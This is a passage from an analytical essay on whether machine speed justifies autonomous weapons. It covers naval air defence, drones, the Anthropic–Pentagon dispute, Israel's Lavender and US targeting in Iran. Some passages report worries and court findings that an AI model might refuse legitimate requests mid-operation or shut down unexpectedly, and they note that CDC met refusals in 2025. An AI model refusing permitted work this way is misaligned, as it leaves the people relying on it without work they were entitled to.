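Training and better displays can help. After the *Vincennes* disaster, a seven-year research programme led the US Navy to redesign parts of the Aegis display that made mistakes more likely. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult and ambiguous cases until they know when to trust Patriot and when to question it. He criticises the Army for relying on rote drills and for moving operators to other jobs before they become proficient. The Army could correct both of these management failures without changing the weapon.

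But training helps least in unusual situations, where the veto matters most. These situations are hard to simulate because nobody knows in advance what they will be, and an operator who has watched a machine succeed for months grows less suspicious of it. Practice may cut the time needed to recognise a familiar problem from twelve seconds to six, but neither practice nor a better screen can supply a flight plan that never reached the ship. On the *Gettysburg*, the data that would have marked the jets as friendly was missing or unreliable.

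The other reply is that holding fire can also kill people, as it did on the *Stark*. Hawley accepts this argument in the case of saturation attacks and warns against trusting the machine too little as well as too much.

The right amount of caution depends on what the target might be. As a rough calculation, suppose that wrongly holding fire would lead to 37 deaths, as on the *Stark*, and wrongly firing would lead to 290, as with the Iranian airliner. If *p* is the probability that the object is hostile, firing leads to fewer deaths on average only when 37*p* > 290(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 89 per cent. If the object must be either an enemy or a friendly jet with two people in it, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent.

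Under humanitarian law, a captain may not trade lives this way, and the calculation assumes that firing always works. But it gives a rough estimate of how much firing near an air route differs from firing where only military aircraft fly.

Estimates of the benefit also need checking. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials said Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later estimated the overall rate at below 9 per cent. According to Bode and Watts, Patriot's reputation from that war encouraged the Army to use the system's automatic mode again in 2003. The Army had also cut training for Patriot crews between the wars.

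If the last few seconds are too short for judgement, a force can simplify the decision the supervisor has to make. A standing order might require the crew to take the gun off automatic whenever the data link fails or a pilot reports coming under fire. The supervisor would then only have to recognise a prearranged signal, not identify each track. Such an order would have suited the situation on the *Gettysburg* that evening, when the link was down for hours. But it would also give an enemy a reason to jam the link or fake a pilot's report just before launching a real missile.

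## How far does the argument reach beyond missile defence?

The speed argument extends fairly well to drone swarms. It is much weaker for a drone that has lost its radio link, because the operator may have had plenty of time to decide before the link failed. It doesn't work for a force that only wants to strike faster than its enemy. People use "too fast for humans" to describe all of these cases as well as incoming missiles, but the reason a person is too slow differs.

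| Situation | Who sets the pace | What would let a person decide |
|---|---|---|
| An incoming missile or shell | The attacker | Earlier detection |
| A swarm of drones | The attacker, mainly through numbers | More officers, or one decision about the whole group |
| A lost radio link | Nobody, since time is not the problem | A link that works |
| A wish to strike faster than the enemy | The force using the weapon | A slower pace, or more people |

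### Many slow drones

Most attack drones are slow. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 50 metres per second, so a radar that detects one 10 km away gives the defenders over three minutes. That is plenty of time to judge one drone, but if a hundred arrive together, a single officer has only about two seconds for each.

Ukraine's air force counted about 810 drones in one Russian attack on the night of 6 to 7 September 2025. They arrived over several hours and across much of the country, so each crew faced far fewer. The total for a whole night is therefore a poor measure of how much time anyone had to decide.

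Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a harder case to Pirate Wires (2026). Hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and a laser guided by AI shoots them down. But a base under threat would normally keep someone awake, and that person could decide within three minutes that a swarm was attacking and switch the laser to automatic. The scenario is therefore a better argument for letting the laser fire at each drone automatically than for letting it also decide when the base is under attack. Even then, the laser could run out of time, because if it needed three seconds to burn through each drone, it would stop only about 66 in 200 seconds.

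Drones have nobody aboard, which makes it easier to justify shooting them down without a human decision. But a base may be flying drones of its own, and a small drone is harder to tell from a harmless object than a missile skimming the sea is. Mako and Al-Thani suggest in their Lieber Institute article that a counter-drone defence in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city. That seems right if the people who switch on the defence know what else is in the air.

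### Drones that lose their link

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals that connect drones to their operators. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Some drones therefore carry a computer that tracks a target the operator has marked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

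The risk of losing the communications link is a strong military reason for autonomy, but it has nothing to do with human reaction time. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 400 metres from a truck. The operator may have watched the truck for five minutes before marking it, and reacting faster would not help once the signal was gone. The drone then homes in on a target that a person has identified, much as a Hellfire missile does. But the operator can no longer call off the attack if someone walks up to the truck in the last 20 seconds.

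If a drone loses its link before the operator has marked a target, and then finds and attacks one, the machine has selected the target. The drone could instead turn back or disable itself, but its side would lose the drone and perhaps a chance to hit something important. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, although the cable limits their range.

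Public statements can easily blur this distinction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy and contrasted them with weapons that automate both the selection of targets and the attack. A drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck is partially autonomous, but a drone that loses its link and then searches for a truck is not.

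### Ninety seconds against a hypersonic missile

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile defence, which would put some of its weapons in space. Michael told Pirate Wires that interceptors in orbit would have 90 seconds to hit a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound, and that it was impractical to station people there to spot the missile and shoot. He suggested that AI could distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use.

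The 90 seconds cannot be the whole warning time for an attack from China, unless the missile came from a submarine or ship close to the coast. At five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 km per second at high altitude, a missile covers only 135 km in 90 seconds and would take nearly two hours to fly 10,000 km. Even an intercontinental ballistic missile, which is much faster, takes about half an hour. The 90 seconds could be the time available to one layer of the defence, such as an interceptor that has to hit the missile while its engines are still burning. For a large ballistic missile, that phase lasts roughly three to five minutes, and detecting the launch takes up part of it.

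The decision also doesn't require people in orbit, because an officer on the ground could approve a shot by radio if the link worked and there was enough time to judge.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael considered such a shot low risk, because it would happen in space and the target would be "something that's trying to get you". He was assuming that the target is known to be hostile, which is the hardest thing to establish. During the first minutes of flight, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead. Launch notices, known launch sites and the rocket's course would help to tell them apart, and his assumption would be fairly safe once a war had begun. In peacetime, an automatic interceptor might destroy another nuclear power's space rocket, which would be a disaster even if nobody aboard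 died.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The 90-second missile was also an example in a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

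The Pentagon raised speed as part of its argument. By Michael's account, he presented Anthropic with scenarios involving a drone swarm and a hypersonic missile, and the company offered an exception for each. He then objected to making exceptions case by case, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

Accounts of what Anthropic offered conflict. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with the company during an attack. That would be absurd with only 90 seconds to respond. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said "every iteration of our proposed contract language" allowed missile defence. Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

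The accounts also differ on the date and the type of missile. Albergotti places the exchange in early December and describes hypersonic missiles. A defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed it at a meeting in January and described an intercontinental ballistic missile. There may have been two conversations, or one that people remember differently.

Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for the two cases where speed matters most. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He also said they need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. Someone could hold all these views and still want a ship's gun to fire by itself, because the gun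 uses a simple test of speed and course that engineers can check much more thoroughly than a language model.

The Pentagon's remaining argument was for flexibility, which is broader than an argument for speed. "All lawful uses" would cover a weapon that hunts parked trucks as well as one that shoots at missiles. Michael was right that nobody can list every future emergency in a contract. But the parties could have defined the exception by type, such as defence against incoming munitions, instead of naming each scenario. Anthropic says its drafts did something close to this.

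Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that on the "All-In" podcast in March, he recalled his alarm at the thought that the software might go down or refuse a request in the middle of a fight. In a weapon with seconds to act, a refusal would be as harmful as a slow human. The district court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it and could not enforce its restrictions technically. On that finding, the company could not switch off a weapon, but a model could still refuse because of its training. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals in 2025, though it was using the ordinary commercial model.

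The courts have split over the dispute without ruling on whether machines may choose targets. On 27 August 2026, the district court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October. Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

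### Twenty seconds for each name

The Israeli system Lavender shows how a force can make its own people too slow. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as software that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a possible target. People decide on each attack and carry it out separately, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon.

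The twenty-second figure comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting in April 2024. The extract in Longreads (2024) attributes it to one source, who said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally took about "20 seconds" to check that a target was male. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The sources were all anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Lieber Institute article also cites a report that 10 per cent of the names were wrong, and a check on sex would catch few such errors.

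The Israeli military (IDF) disputes most of this. In its published reply to the Guardian, the IDF says that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the IDF also rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

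The denial about AI is hard to accept as it stands. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The Conversation cites a 2021 Israeli press report in which an intelligence official said the country had won its first "AI war". The denial about procedure is harder to test, since officers may skip independent checks even when a rule requires them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

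There is much better evidence that the machines produced targets quickly. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that their tools generate as many targets in days as once took a year. +972 Magazine makes the considerably stronger claim that the tools produce more targets in one day than people could in a year.

If Lavender marked 30,000 people, a figure chosen for illustration from within the reported "tens of thousands", checking each for 20 seconds would take 167 hours in total. Checking each for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours, or about 21 officers working daily eight-hour shifts for a month, which an army at war could manage. If the checks really lasted 20 seconds, it was because commanders wanted more strikes sooner or thought longer checks unnecessary, not because the targets left them no time.

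Part of the process may have been urgent. Human Rights Watch describes another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, reportedly often a family home. He might soon leave, so the strike may have had to be quick, but officers could have judged carefully, days earlier, whether he was a fighter. They would still have to check at the time who else was in the house, and they would be more likely to get that wrong if hurried.

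### A thousand targets in a day

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds on average.

A rate of one target every 86 seconds does not show that anyone decided in 86 seconds, because several people can check targets at once. Checking each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in a day on twelve-hour shifts. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war. An outsider would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they spent and how often they rejected one to judge whether the pace was too fast for people. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’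 in Iran conflict* reports the military's position that humans make the final decisions, but that position does not establish any of these facts.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The software reportedly ran Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, the model had played.

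If the intelligence was out of date, the important step was to compare it with something recent. Unlike the defenders of a ship, whoever approved this target could probably have waited a day to do so, because a school does not move and nothing reported about this strike suggests that the building was about to harm anyone. Speed still has military value in such a campaign, because an enemy under attack can move its launchers or fire them. But that is a much stronger reason to decide quickly about launchers than about every building on the target list.

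### When both sides speed up

A faster missile gives the other side less time to respond. In the ship example, raising the missile's speed from 300 to 900 metres per second cut the time available after detection at the horizon from 84 seconds to 24. The navy facing the faster missile then has more reason to leave its guns on automatic, which gives its enemy more reason to build still faster missiles or fire more of them at once. The American forecast that autonomy will suit more situations could come true partly because of this cycle.

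Faster targeting has a similar effect on land. A country that expects to lose its launchers within a day is under pressure to use them first, perhaps on a warning that nobody has properly checked. Interceptors can relieve some of that pressure, as the United States argues.

Two automatic systems could also start shooting at each other. For example, two hostile warships 3 km apart might each have a gun that automatically fires back at the source of any attack. If a false radar track causes one gun to fire, its shells take ten seconds to arrive and the other ship's system takes six seconds to respond. The return fire triggers the first gun again, so one ship or the other fires a shot or burst every 16 seconds. If an officer takes five minutes to order a ceasefire, as on the *Gettysburg*, there is time for 18 replies, and the order stops only the gun on that officer's ship. One of the ships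 would probably be out of action well before then.

Two automatic guns could keep a battle going by themselves if they fired at each other's ships, but not if they shot only at incoming missiles, because neither would send the other a missile to shoot at. The danger comes when a force connects fast defence to automatic return fire, or lets its defences fire at crewed aircraft and boats that might only be passing. Requiring a person to approve any return fire would stop the automatic exchange, and so would a limit of one automatic reply.

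RAND, an American research institute, tested related ideas in a war game, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players represented countries with many autonomous systems in a future crisis, and could choose how much autonomy to give them. They used those settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. The game is a warning that this can happen even when people control the settings, but one exploratory game cannot show how often it would happen or whether slower systems would have prevented the escalation.

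Automatic trading has produced something similar. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. During the worst minutes, trading programs were selling rapidly to one another. A five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, but no outside authority can impose such a pause on opposing navies.

### The force that waits

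Armed forces argue that the slower side loses. Mako and Al-Thani list this among the arguments that American delegates repeat in Geneva. The delegates say that fixed standards of human control would weaken a force against enemies that accept no such standards. Michael made the same argument about drone swarms and underwater vehicles, pointing to China.

The argument from speed is hard to dispute for missile defence but less persuasive for attacks, where the human decision may be a small part of the delay. Suppose it takes an hour to find a launcher, confirm it, assign an aircraft and reach it, and an officer's review takes five minutes of that. Removing the review saves about 8 per cent of the time. Faster communications or a closer aircraft might save more and keep the review. If software shortens everything else to ten minutes, the same review takes a third of the total, and commanders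 will want to cut it. +972 Magazine describes roughly this pattern in Gaza, where generating targets quickly created a need to approve them quickly.

Acting faster can also waste effort or do harm when the target is wrong, as when a force bombs an empty building or shoots down its own aircraft. According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC has warned that a higher tempo can prevent people from examining the information behind a target. This time pressure makes automation bias worse.

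According to Varella, the Interagency Institute recommends keeping the pace of operations within human cognitive limits. A ship under missile attack cannot do this, because the enemy sets the pace. But a headquarters compiling a list of buildings to strike could cap the number of targets each officer reviews in an hour, leaving the rest for later. It could use a faster procedure for launchers that are about to fire.

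A state that accepts such a cap is at a disadvantage if its enemy does not. Both sides might prefer a slower contest with less fear of a sudden mistake, yet each would be tempted to speed up in secret. Rivals have sometimes agreed on limits anyway. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's passing ships. A captain could see whether the other side was keeping that promise, but nobody can tell by watching another ship whether its guns are set to fire without a human decision.
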